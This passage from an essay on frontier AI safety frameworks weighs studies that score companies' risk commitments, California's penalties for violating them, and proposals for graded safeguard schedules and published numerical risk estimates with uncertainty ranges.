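If a company promises to add a particular safeguard at a particular threshold, outsiders can at least check whether it has the safeguard. A promise to respond in proportion to the risk is much harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that developers already leave themselves a lot of discretion. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%.

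Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most companies qualified major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better suited to helping companies improve their own practices than to holding them to account. Their scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and involve some subjective judgement. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite and Google DeepMind's tracked levels. But the complaint that companies leave themselves too much discretion applies at least as strongly to a promise of "proportionate" treatment.

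This matters in California, where a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that had promised four safeguards at 80 and supplied three would struggle to deny a violation, but one that had promised a proportionate response could argue that three were enough.

The difficulty, though, comes more from leaving the response unspecified than from having degrees. Tax offices can enforce graded duties because the law sets the tax due at each income. Stelling and colleagues recommend a scheme that could work similarly. A company would pair each level on a measure of danger with a required level on a measure of how well its safeguards work, add a safety margin, and commit to pausing if it couldn't meet the requirement. A series of such pairs would form a graded schedule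 that outsiders could check. Stelling and colleagues also found that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a good deal without inventing new practices.

### Numbers nobody has earned

A precise score can look more reliable than it is. For example, Anthropic's policy required a sixfold buffer a year before the company acknowledged that its tests couldn't establish it. A published distance of "four months" could mislead people in the same way if progress suddenly sped up or the test stopped measuring what mattered.

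Collman, Rogero and Brewer make the opposite complaint in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, arguing that leaving numbers out creates false confidence. Their critique covers five frameworks in versions up to March 2025, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it as its authors' own view. To show the problem, they insert missing words into the companies' sentences, so that Google DeepMind's "models that pose risks" becomes models that the company assesses to pose risks. Without those words, a reader can easily mistake a test result for a fact about the model.

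They want each developer to publish an estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the remaining risk it will accept, and how often its tests wrongly clear or wrongly flag a model. They also ask what "cannot rule out" means. If it means the chance isn't zero, it applies to almost anything, so a developer should state the confidence level it has in mind. In the example above, the two cut-offs set that level, since a model exactly at 80 has a 5% chance of scoring low enough for the developer to rule the danger out.

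Collman and colleagues expect people to dispute any numbers the companies publish, and say that this is largely the point. They believe that honest figures would show the risk to be unacceptable, and that companies avoid producing them for that reason. The narrower argument about testing doesn't depend on that belief. "Not crossed" is also a confident statement, while a score of 76 with a range from 71 to 81 shows the uncertainty. The range should account for known biases as well as chance error, or it will be too narrow.

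Another of their criticisms is that there may be no single minimum set of abilities a model needs to cause a given harm. Deep practical knowledge of biology might be enough to help create a pathogen, but so might an exceptional ability to learn new skills, or to plan and delegate a long project. A model could be 20 points from the threshold on a biology test and still be close to dangerous by another route. Instead of publishing a single distance, a developer would need to report the distance along each route it has identified, treat the shortest as the one that counts, and admit that it may have missed a route.

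Some of these figures could help an attacker choose a model or reveal to a rival how a company's research is going. Anthropic already allows itself to redact Risk Reports for such reasons, but must disclose that it has done so. Collman and colleagues would accept numerical estimates in closed sessions as a minimum, if the auditors and regulators present could recognise inadequate safeguards and had the power to stop dangerous work.
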